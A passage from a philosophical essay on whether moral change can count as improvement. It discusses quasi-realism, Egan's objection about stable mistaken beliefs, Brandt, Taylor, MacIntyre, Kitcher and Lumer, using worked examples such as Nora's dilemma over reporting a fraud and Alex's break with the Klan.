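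Andy Egan argued in *Quasi-realism and fundamental moral error* (2007) that Blackburn's account fails for the deepest mistakes. Egan calls a belief stable if no change that the believer would endorse as an improvement would lead them to abandon it. The ideally coherent Caligula may have a stable belief that he should torture people, and most of us would say that he is mistaken. But on Blackburn's account I can't say that any belief of my own is both stable and mistaken, because if it were mistaken, some improvement would lead me to abandon it.

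The difference comes from whose standards count as improvement at each point:

| Whose belief | Standards that decide whether it is stable | Standards I use to decide whether it is mistaken | Could it be both? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Caligula's | Caligula's | Mine | Yes |
| Mine | Mine | Mine | No |

So I have a guarantee against one kind of error even before I look at any evidence about how well I reason. Egan thinks this is smug in just the way Blackburn wanted to avoid.

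"Improvement" here has no neutral meaning. Ridge (2015) explains in *I Might Be Fundamentally Mistaken* that what counts as an improvement by your own standards depends on what you admire. The young Alex might have admired toughness and considered it an improvement to stop feeling pity. Sinclair and Chamberlain's definition also depends on the person's own standards. They define improvement as a better fit between people's attitudes and their standards for forming attitudes. For example, somebody who disapproves of relying on hearsay improves by giving up a view that rests only on hearsay.

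People may also revise those standards. Bex-Priestley imagines a Great Hall of possible observers, arranged by qualities such as how informed and sensitive they are. Suppose I admire Irene, who knows more than I do and is more sensitive. Irene may see room for improvement in herself and admire Jon, and so on, until we reach Edna, who wouldn't change anything about herself. On this view, when I wonder whether I'm mistaken, I am wondering whether Edna would disagree with me. But nothing guarantees that everyone's path leads to Edna, since Caligula may already see no room for improvement in himself.

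Blackburn replied to Egan in 2009 that a belief must be true if no real improvement would undermine it, but could be false even if nothing I could recognise as an improvement would undermine it. There might be improvements I couldn't recognise, so I could be wrong in a way I would never correct. This seems sensible to say about the young Alex, who couldn't see that becoming more sympathetic would improve him. But Köhler objected in 2015 that Blackburn doesn't explain what attitude people express when they say it about themselves. If calling a change an improvement means endorsing it, it is hard to see how I could endorse a change while counting it among those I couldn't endorse.

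Ridge thinks Egan has confused what would happen with what could happen. I can believe that the sun will rise tomorrow and still admit a small chance that it won't. Similarly, I can believe that my opposition to torture would survive every improvement while admitting that it might not. So I can consistently think "this belief of mine is stable, but it might be mistaken." That thought is inconsistent only if I am completely certain that the belief is stable, and anyone that certain is smug, whether or not they are an expressivist.

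Bex-Priestley replies that the problem doesn't depend on certainty. I may have no idea which of my beliefs are stable, but I can ask what would follow if one of them were. A realist can say that it might still be false. An expressivist who said this would have to think that the belief might not survive some change that, as a stable belief, it must survive. So expressivists must accept that if one of their beliefs is stable, it is true. Bex-Priestley concludes that Egan is right about the asymmetry, and that quasi-realists can't say everything that realists say.

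But Bex-Priestley doesn't think this is much of a loss. People can still doubt any of their moral beliefs, however dear to them, as long as they think there is some way they could come to correct the belief if it is false. *Gibbardian Humility* (2014) also tries to weaken Egan's objection, by considering what sort of vice smugness is. In everyday life, a smug person won't listen to others, and quasi-realists can listen as well as anyone.

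This is reassuring about how we treat strangers, but less so about changes in our own values. Bex-Priestley says that people have to check whether their past and future selves are like Caligula, just as they would check anybody else. So the older Alex can think that his younger self was beyond correction, but not that he is now. At 25, Alex could have thought the same about his older self. Everyone has this guarantee about their present self, so it is no evidence that their present values are better than the ones they replaced.

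### The same words with opposite values

If the young Alex had foreseen that he would turn against the Klan, he could have said that the change would be a deterioration even if he came to be glad of it. The older Alex could say the same about going back to his old values. Each can consistently call his own judgement true and the other's false.

Quasi-realists can agree that both Alexes have an equal right to these words if that means only that both are consistent. If it means that both are equally justified, it is a moral verdict, and people who oppose racism have no reason to accept it. In his commentary on Dworkin, Blackburn writes that only a value can establish or undermine another value. He considers the possibility that Nietzsche really did think sympathy was bad, and says he could hardly avoid regarding Nietzsche as a weirdo, a monster or a poser, although he could "walk around and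 worry about it for a while".

This seems right about people who already have a firm view. We don't have to think less of our own sentences because a racist can copy their form. But he can just as easily copy Sinclair and Chamberlain's explanation of why careful reflection leads to the truth. The young Alex could say that what people deserve depends on their race, that careful reflection makes him aware of their race, and that he then responds appropriately. We would reject his first claim, as he would reject ours. Sinclair and Chamberlain think that anyone who asks for a deeper explanation wrongly expects moral judgement to work like perception.

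Other theories may be able to borrow the quasi-realist's approach. Critics often object that reductive realism, the view that normative properties are natural or descriptive properties, implies that two people who make conflicting judgements can both be right. Streumer (2025) argues in *Quasi-Realism for Realists* that reductive realists can use the quasi-realists' strategy to answer this objection, and that the remaining difference between the two views is unimportant. If so, being able to condemn a change from within one's own values is no reason to prefer quasi-realism to reductive realism.

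Nora's undecided friend is in a harder position than either Alex, because she has no firm view about loyalty and honesty to judge from. Quasi-realists can tell her to think about the victims of the fraud and about what it is like to be betrayed by someone you trusted. That may be good advice, and it may help her form an opinion. But if she asks why reflection should bring her closer to the truth, and not just to wherever her existing attitudes lead, they can only answer with further moral judgements, and she may be undecided about those too.

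## Can the way in which values changed show whether they improved?

Nora's undecided friend can't say whether honesty matters more than loyalty, but she may still have views about how Nora's values changed. If a blow to the head had reversed the weights Nora gives to honesty and loyalty, her friend would probably trust the new weights less than if Nora had spent years thinking about fraud and its victims. People often judge beliefs in this way. A juror who doesn't know whether the defendant is guilty can still trust a witness who saw the robbery more than one who heard a rumour.

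To help the friend, a test of this kind would have to give the same result whatever her values were. Nora would also need some reason to care about the result. And the test would have to settle cases like Nora's, where neither set of values contains a mistake of fact or logic.

### Becoming more consistent

Perhaps values improve when they become more consistent. Suppose the young Alex, while still in the Klan, accepts three statements about the people he hates: "members of that group count for less", "all persons count equally" and "members of that group are persons". They can't all be true, but he can remove the inconsistency by giving up any one of them.

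| Statement he gives up | What he then believes |
|---|---|
| "Members of that group count for less" | They are persons, and they count as much as anyone |
| "All persons count equally" | They are persons, but some persons count for less |
| "Members of that group are persons" | All persons count equally, but they aren't persons |

Logic gives no reason to prefer any of the three repairs. There are eight ways to accept or reject three statements, and consistency rules out only the one in which Alex accepts them all. By this test, he improves as much by becoming a more thorough racist as by becoming an egalitarian. Nora's values were consistent throughout, so the test can't show whether they improved or deteriorated.

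Facts can rule out one of the repairs, which is to deny that the people Alex hates are persons. If a person is any being that can feel, reason and make its own decisions, that denial is a factual mistake. Sauer, in *Moral Teleology* (2023), thinks consistency has force against people who exclude outsiders because they grant moral status to their own group on the grounds that its members have feelings or reason, and outsiders turn out to have these to the same degree. But Sauer accepts that restricting moral concern to one's own group is not contradictory. If Alex says that skin colour is what matters, he has no inconsistency left to resolve. The facts therefore don't settle the choice between equality and racism, which is the choice he needed the test to help him make.

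Alex could resolve a conflict between his values by keeping whichever he holds more deeply. Street's theory roughly implies this, but a committed racist would then have to give up equality. Realists also have to answer Street's point about reflection, since Alex could remove every conflict among his values and still be far from any independent truth.

### Facing all the facts

Brandt proposed a more demanding test in *A Theory of the Good and the Right* (1979), based on whether a person's desires would survive repeated, vivid reflection on the facts. He called this reflection cognitive psychotherapy, and nobody may use moral language, rewards, threats or the prestige of an expert to influence its outcome. For example, a woman who has avoided dogs since one bit her as a child might lose her aversion if she fully took in how rarely dogs bite. By this test, a change in values would be an improvement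 if it replaced desires that would fade under such reflection with desires that would last.

Brandt meant the process to be free of values, but someone has to decide which facts are relevant, how vividly to picture them and when to stop. These decisions can determine the result. Suppose Nora gives honesty a weight between 0 and 1, which moves halfway to 1 whenever she pictures the victims' losses and halfway to 0 whenever she pictures her friend's arrest. If she reports the fraud only when her final weight is above 0.5, her choice depends on which of the two she pictures last.

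| Starting weight | Victims first, then friend | Friend first, then victims |
|---|---|---|
| Old Nora, 0.2 | 0.6, then 0.3: conceal | 0.1, then 0.55: report |
| New Nora, 0.8 | 0.9, then 0.45: conceal | 0.4, then 0.7: report |

If both Noras keep alternating, the difference between them disappears. Each ends up swinging between about one third after picturing the friend and two thirds after picturing the victims. This is encouraging in one way, because people who began with opposite values have come to agree. But what they agree on depends on when they stop, and no fact about the fraud determines when they should stop.

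Real people's values may be more stable than this, and some orders of reflection are obviously unfair. We could require Nora to picture everyone's interests at once and equally vividly. But the old Nora thinks a friend's ruin deserves more of her attention than a stranger's loss, so by requiring equal attention we would be siding against her in the dispute.

Vividness can also change desires without correcting anything. A surgeon who pictured every incision in detail might lose her wish to operate, even though she had learned nothing that counted against surgery. Brandt also accepted that some desires might be too firmly fixed for any amount of information to remove, and he didn't count these as irrational. If Caligula's desire to torture people is one of them, it passes Brandt's test.

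The test has the most authority when a desire depends on a false belief. The woman who avoids dogs wants to avoid danger, so she has her own reason to accept the result. But if the earlier Nora learned that a certain course of reflection would make her care less about her friend, she could reasonably ask whether it would reveal something she had missed or just wear her down.

### Could the change have gone the other way?

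Charles Taylor tries to explain when people whose values change have come to see something they had missed. In *Explanation and Practical Reason*, he argues that people despair of settling moral disputes because they look for "criteria", considerations that both sides must accept and that are enough to prove one side right. Deep disputes seldom provide any. But Taylor thinks we can sometimes show that moving from one view to another is a gain, even if we have no outside standard for comparing them.

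He takes the idea from Alasdair MacIntyre, who applied it to science. Aristotelian physicists held that nothing moves unless something is moving it, so they had trouble explaining why a cannonball keeps going after it leaves the cannon. They looked in vain for whatever was pushing it. Galileo's view that continued motion doesn't need a pusher solved the problem and explained why the Aristotelians had been stuck on it. Nobody could tell an equally plausible story in which a follower of Galileo came to understand more by becoming an Aristotelian.

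MacIntyre thought that ordinary people face similar breakdowns in their understanding. His examples in *Epistemological crises, dramatic narrative, and the philosophy of science* (MacIntyre, 2006; first published in 1977) include a man whose employer suddenly fires him although he thought his colleagues valued him highly, and someone who falls out of love and wonders how they could have been so wrong about the other person. Lutz (2019), in *Narrative and the Rationality of Traditions*, writes that MacIntyre later thought people could resolve such a crisis only by solving the problem that caused it, explaining why their old view was open to that kind of failure, and fitting both into a larger story about themselves or their tradition.

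A change in values can meet these requirements. Taylor discusses the gruesome public executions of the eighteenth century, which horrify most people now. The spectators knew that pain was bad, but they believed that society mirrored a meaningful cosmic order, which a terrible crime damaged and a terrible punishment helped to restore. When people stopped believing in this order, they lost the reason that had outweighed the badness of the pain. Taylor acknowledges that other causes contributed, but thinks that this one makes the change partly rational.

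He says something similar about the status of women. Opponents of equality in the nineteenth-century West generally granted that women were human beings, and that this was some reason to treat them as equals. So they had to explain why equality was impossible, for example by claiming that women were less capable. Many of these excuses were discredited when women got the chance to do things they were supposedly incapable of.

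These are good arguments, but they work because the older outlook relied on a false belief about the cosmos or about women's abilities. The changes were therefore largely derived, in Strohmaier and Messerli's sense, and such changes were already fairly easy to judge. Nora's beliefs about the fraud, however, stayed the same.

### Getting over a confusion

Taylor's third kind of argument may seem more useful for Nora because it doesn't begin by comparing how well the two views perform. Sometimes we know that a change is a gain because of the kind of change it is. Suppose you think you see a pink elephant in a classroom, so you rub your eyes and look again. You trust the second look more, even if you still see the elephant, because you know that looking carefully reduces mistakes.

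In one of Taylor's examples, a boy called Pete screams at his parents and bullies his younger siblings. He has a vague sense that his family is cheating him. Later he realises that he had assumed they owed him more because he was the eldest. He would never have endorsed that principle openly, and he rejects it as soon as he recognises it. Taylor thinks Pete can be confident that he has grown morally, because he changed by clearing up a confusion.

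Pete's change has a direction, since he could hardly become confused again and regard that as a discovery. But clearing up the confusion only showed him what he had been assuming. He gave up the assumption because it conflicted with his other values. A boy whose family had always passed the farm to the eldest son might make the same discovery about himself and decide that he had been right to feel cheated. He too would have become clearer, but he would have reached the opposite view.

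People can also lose a good value by correcting a mistake. Suppose a shopkeeper gives generously to the poor because he believes, without having put it into words, that generous people don't fall ill. When he notices this belief, he finds it ridiculous and stops giving. He couldn't go back without deceiving himself, so the change passes Taylor's test. The change shows that he never valued the poor as much as he seemed to, but it would be odd to call his new indifference an improvement.

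According to Taylor, a person can also reduce error by recognising a relevant factor that they had ignored. The new Nora might therefore say that she used to neglect the victims. But the old Nora knew about them and gave them little weight. If Nora went back to her old values, she could say that her years with the auditors had made her neglect what friends owe one another. To decide which was neglect, we would have to know how much weight each consideration deserves, which is what we were trying to find out.

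There is an asymmetry between two views when one contains a difficulty that its holders can recognise, the other resolves it, and nothing similar happens in reverse. There is no asymmetry if both views are coherent and well informed, and each can explain the other only as a failure to care enough about something. Taylor accepts that reason is powerless against someone who clearly and wholeheartedly rejects a basic value, but he thinks such people are rarer than philosophers suppose. Even Nazis, he says, didn't openly reject the ban on murder, but made absurd excuses about why it didn't protect their victims. That may be right about Nazis, but Nora doesn't need an excuse to think that loyalty matters more than honesty, or the reverse.

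Taylor also holds that a successful argument shows only that the later view is better than the earlier one, or "less false", and that a third view might be better than either. MacIntyre similarly thought that people who have come through one crisis should expect that they may face another. Lutz reports that MacIntyre contrasted Hamlet, who comes to doubt his ways of judging what is true, with Jane Austen's Emma, who simply exchanges her mistake for what she takes to be the truth. MacIntyre complained that most philosophers have been like Emma.

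### Conversion and the stories people tell about it

Moral conversion often feels like a discovery. Sauer describes a fraudster or a philanderer who would much rather have stayed as he was but feels forced to see his conduct differently. He didn't adopt his new values for his own convenience, so this feeling can seem to be a sign that they are right.

But people can feel just as compelled when they change for the worse. Sauer quotes the philosopher Bruce Waller, who attributes his belief that it is wrong to cause animals unnecessary suffering to having seen *Bambi* at an impressionable age. Waller says that if he had seen *Rambo* instead, he would have been a contented meat-eater. He keeps his belief despite knowing this, but he doesn't treat the force of the experience as evidence for it.

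According to *MacIntyre Narrative Rationality and Faith* (2001), MacIntyre thinks that moving from one religious tradition to another can be rational if the second has the resources to solve a crisis in the first. A strong experience alone is not enough. A convert who can't identify such a crisis may still be right, but the story of the conversion gives other people no reason to think so.

Catherine Wilson uses stories of this kind to explain how there could be moral progress, and even moral truth, without the stance-independent facts that realists believe in. She compares moral judgements to scientific conjectures, which we test against the evidence together with many other beliefs. A judgement about late-term abortion, for example, stands for a set of beliefs about what a fetus is and how abortion affects women and society. People who hold the better set can eventually convince others that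 it is better, and we can tell the story of their success in only one direction. Wilson thinks we can then call the judgement true, and say that it was always wrong for Roman fathers to kill unwanted infants. If we can tell an equally good story in either direction, the judgement is probably neither true nor false.

On Wilson's view, there is probably no truth about whether Nora improved, because her ten years can be told equally well as a story of growing honesty or of fading loyalty. Someone who thinks there is a truth, even if neither the earlier nor the later Nora can demonstrate it, will reject this conclusion.

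Her account of the one-way cases is less secure. As Sauer points out, we say that oxygen explained combustion before anyone knew it because there were facts about burning that didn't depend on anyone's opinion. If there are no such facts about morality, it is unclear what takes their place in the case of the Roman fathers. And if a story runs in one direction only because the people who could have told the other version lost the argument or died out, that isn't evidence that they were wrong.

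### Doing the job of ethics better

Philip Kitcher also thinks there can be progress without independent moral facts, and he measures it by what ethics is for. *Moral Progress* (Musschenga and Meynen, 2017) summarises the theory he set out in 2011. Early humans cared about one another enough to live in small groups, but not enough to do so easily. Some took help without returning it, and quarrels threatened to break up the group. Kitcher calls such lapses altruism failures. Learning to follow rules let people behave as if they cared more than they did, which reduced the trouble and eventually allowed them to live in larger groups. As their lives became more complicated, people acquired new desires, and they came to use ethics to manage conflicts among these as well.

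On this view, values improve when they become better at remedying altruism failures. Sauer compares them to wheels, which have improved enormously since prehistory without becoming truer. The test also clearly applies to Owen, the nurse who comes to enjoy frightening his patients. By this standard his new values are worse, even if he and all his colleagues approve of them, because they cause the sort of trouble that ethics developed to prevent.

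Nora's case is harder to judge. A reputation for loyalty may prevent more conflict than strict honesty in a village where everyone depends on a few close friends, but honesty may prevent more in a city, where people have to trust strangers with their savings. The same change could therefore be an improvement in one place and a deterioration in the other. These two judgments are consistent, and a realist might make them too, but they mean we would need to know a lot about Nora's surroundings to judge her values.

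The standard can also give conflicting results. In *Moral progress – criteria and examples*, Lumer (2025) finds three separate criteria in Kitcher's theory: making up for failures of altruism, reducing social tension and succeeding in competition with other groups. A peaceful and egalitarian society might do well on the first two but fail the third by losing a war to a brutal neighbour.

In other cases the standard is clear but seems wrong. Wilson points out that a society might keep the peace by assigning everyone a rigid role that later generations recognise as immoral. Allen Buchanan and Russell Powell object that Kitcher can't explain why it is progress to care about severely disabled people or animals, who may have little to offer in return for cooperation and can't cause much trouble if ignored. Sauer replies that people love their disabled relatives and will campaign for them, so ignoring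 them does threaten the peace. This is a good reply for disabled people who have families, but it doesn't obviously help animals such as chickens, and it makes disabled people's moral status depend on whether someone else will campaign for them.

Even if Kitcher is right about the function of ethics, we can ask why serving it makes values better. A thumbscrew can also become better at its function, but that isn't a moral improvement. *Prospects for pure procedural moral progress* (2023) argues that Kitcher's answer is ambiguous. Our ancestors found quarrels unpleasant, so they had a self-interested reason to want rules that prevented them. It doesn't follow that preventing quarrels is morally good, or that making people more altruistic matters for its own sake. Kitcher made much the same objection to the biologist E. O. Wilson, who wanted to base ethics on certain deep human desires but didn't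 explain why those desires had priority over others.

A constructivist could say that nearly everyone has a reason to want the rules that protect cooperation. But this argument, like Driver's appeal to human psychology, doesn't cover the exceptions, such as a man who would rather rule his neighbors by fear than cooperate with them.

Amanda Roth's account of progress as problem-solving is broader. Sauer explains that for Roth a problem arises when people's beliefs, values and experience of life conflict, and that solving it may involve changing their goals as well as finding better means to them. But some solutions are appalling, such as ending teenage pregnancy by forcibly sterilising all minors. Roth answers that a real solution must not create more serious problems, and that what counts as a solution depends on background values. This rules out the sterilisation example, but only by using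 values to decide which problems are serious. Before her values changed, Nora thought the serious problem was that a friend couldn't rely on her, but afterwards she thought it was the victims' losses.

### Following the right procedure

In 2021 Kitcher proposed that moral progress comes from a certain kind of conversation. Everyone a decision might affect takes part, has the best available information, and treats the others as equals and with sympathy. They first agree on which problems are urgent and then look for a response they could all endorse. Individuals can't hold such a conversation every time they face a moral problem, so they should try to imagine how it would go.

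*Prospects for pure procedural moral progress* interprets this as a claim about what progress is, and explains it with a distinction from Rawls. A procedure might be a reliable way of reaching results that are good by some other standard, as a trial is a fairly reliable way of convicting the guilty, or there might be no other standard, as in Rawls's gambling example. On a purely procedural view, moral progress is like the gambling example in that a change is progress because the right procedure led to it, so a change that the procedure endorses indefinitely can't be a mistake.

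To apply this to Nora, we would imagine her discussing the fraud with her friend, the victims and anyone else involved. They might well agree that she should report it, since the victims have a lot to complain about. But the conversation isn't neutral between her old and new values, because it requires her to have as much sympathy for the victims as for her friend, and she used to think that friends had a special claim on her. The difficulty is greater for the young Alex, because the rule that all participants are equals amounts to the second statement in his inconsistent triad. If he kept his racism and gave up that statement, he would also reject the conversation.

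Kitcher would defend these rules by appealing to history. He thinks we can discover them by studying clear cases of moral progress, such as the abolition of slavery, and asking what the people who achieved it had in common. This is a sensible way to find out what we admire, but we choose the cases by our present values, and a defender of slavery would have chosen different ones.

The procedure can also miss wrongs that nobody complains about. Kitcher imagines a society in which women accept that certain ambitions are not for them. If no woman objects, sympathetic men may conclude that nothing is wrong, and the subject never comes up. He recommends that societies review such restrictions from time to time, even if nobody has challenged them.

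*Prospects for pure procedural moral progress* doubts that a purely procedural view can justify this. Even if the women's acceptance comes from generations of men telling them what to think, that isn't enough to discount it, because people can have good values for bad reasons. Without a standard beyond the conversation, we can't say in advance that an ideal conversation would reject the women's values. The requirement of full information would correct any false beliefs they hold about their abilities or about what is natural. If they still saw no problem, a pure proceduralist would have to accept that there wasn't one or appeal to a standard outside the procedure.

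The paper recommends accepting the first of these consequences, on the grounds that people can hardly ever discover alone that something is morally wrong and must learn it from others. It leaves open whether another purely procedural view could do better. One suggestion is that morality might be a joint project that creates facts, as shared practices create facts about money and marriage. Moral facts would then be independent of what any one person thinks, but a society could change them by changing its practices, and we would again want to know whether the change was for the better.

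### Where can a justification start?

Karnofsky's readers complained that judging the past by today's standards is circular, and one could say the same about all these tests. Lumer probably has the most detailed answer.

Lumer separates progress in moral theory from progress in moral practice. A theory can improve in the way that other theories do, when people give up a belief that turns out to rest on a false premise or find stronger support for one they already hold. Only once we have a well-supported account of what is morally desirable can we use it to judge changes in people's conduct and institutions. The argument runs in four steps:

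1. Work out what a concept of moral value is for, and what conditions it has to meet to be useful to people.
2. Define a concept that meets those conditions.
3. Use it to assess moral rules, virtues and institutions.
4. Use it to judge whether historical changes were progress.

Lumer thinks this avoids the circle because the last step plays no part in supporting the first two. Someone who replaces one theory with another argues, for instance, that the old one relied on a bad inference, and only afterwards calls the change progress. They don't argue that the new theory is better because it came later or because it is progress. A standard can develop over a long history without depending on that history for its support.

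This is a good answer to the charge as it stands, but it leaves open what supports the first step. If every justification needs another, we have to go on for ever, argue in a circle or stop somewhere arbitrary, a problem philosophers call the Münchhausen trilemma. Lumer stops at the way people make simple choices, which is to compare the expected results of their options and take the one they like better. Nothing justifies this way of choosing, but Lumer doesn't consider it arbitrary, because evolution favoured it and people can't help using it.

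Lumer then argues that people with conflicting interests would each benefit from a shared standard for settling disputes. The standard has to appeal to something they all care about, and Lumer proposes the sympathy that people feel for others they have no special connection to. Since people respond more strongly to suffering than to pleasure, a standard based on this sympathy gives extra importance to helping those who are badly off, a view called prioritarianism.

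Suppose that if Nora reported the fraud, her friend's well-being would fall from 100 to 64 and a poor victim's would rise from 9 to 36. Total well-being would fall by 9, so someone who cared only about the total would conceal the fraud. A prioritarian might instead add up the square roots of each person's well-being, one of many possible formulas. The friend's score would fall from 10 to 8 and the victim's would rise from 3 to 6, so reporting would be better by 1 point. For Lumer, a virtue such as honesty is good because of its usual effects on well-being, so if most of Nora's decisions were like this one, her values improved.

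The verdict is definite, and Nora can't change it by changing her mind. But its authority depends on whether people share the starting point. Lumer admits that sympathy for strangers is only a small part of what people want. The old Nora feels it too, and may still care much more about her friend. The young Alex presumably felt much less of it for some strangers than for others, so he might not have agreed to a standard that treated them alike. And as Enoch argued about agency, the fact that people can't help caring about something doesn't show they should.

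Some philosophers hope to avoid these disputes with a standard that is neutral between moral theories. Dale Jamieson suggested counting a change as progress if it makes things better or makes right actions more common. Lumer objects that the same change could then be both progress and regress. If Nora's whole town became more honest but less happy, people who care about duties and people who care about well-being would give opposite verdicts, and both would be correct under that standard.

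Lumer therefore thinks we have to rely on a particular moral theory and defend it as well as we can. Every coherent theory of progress will then count as the most advanced so far by its own standard. Lumer finds this embarrassing but unavoidable, and says we can still compare how well theories are justified. A theory built around loyalty could be included in that comparison. If it contained no false premise or bad inference, Nora's friend would have to compare its starting point with Lumer's, and she might find that she cares about both.
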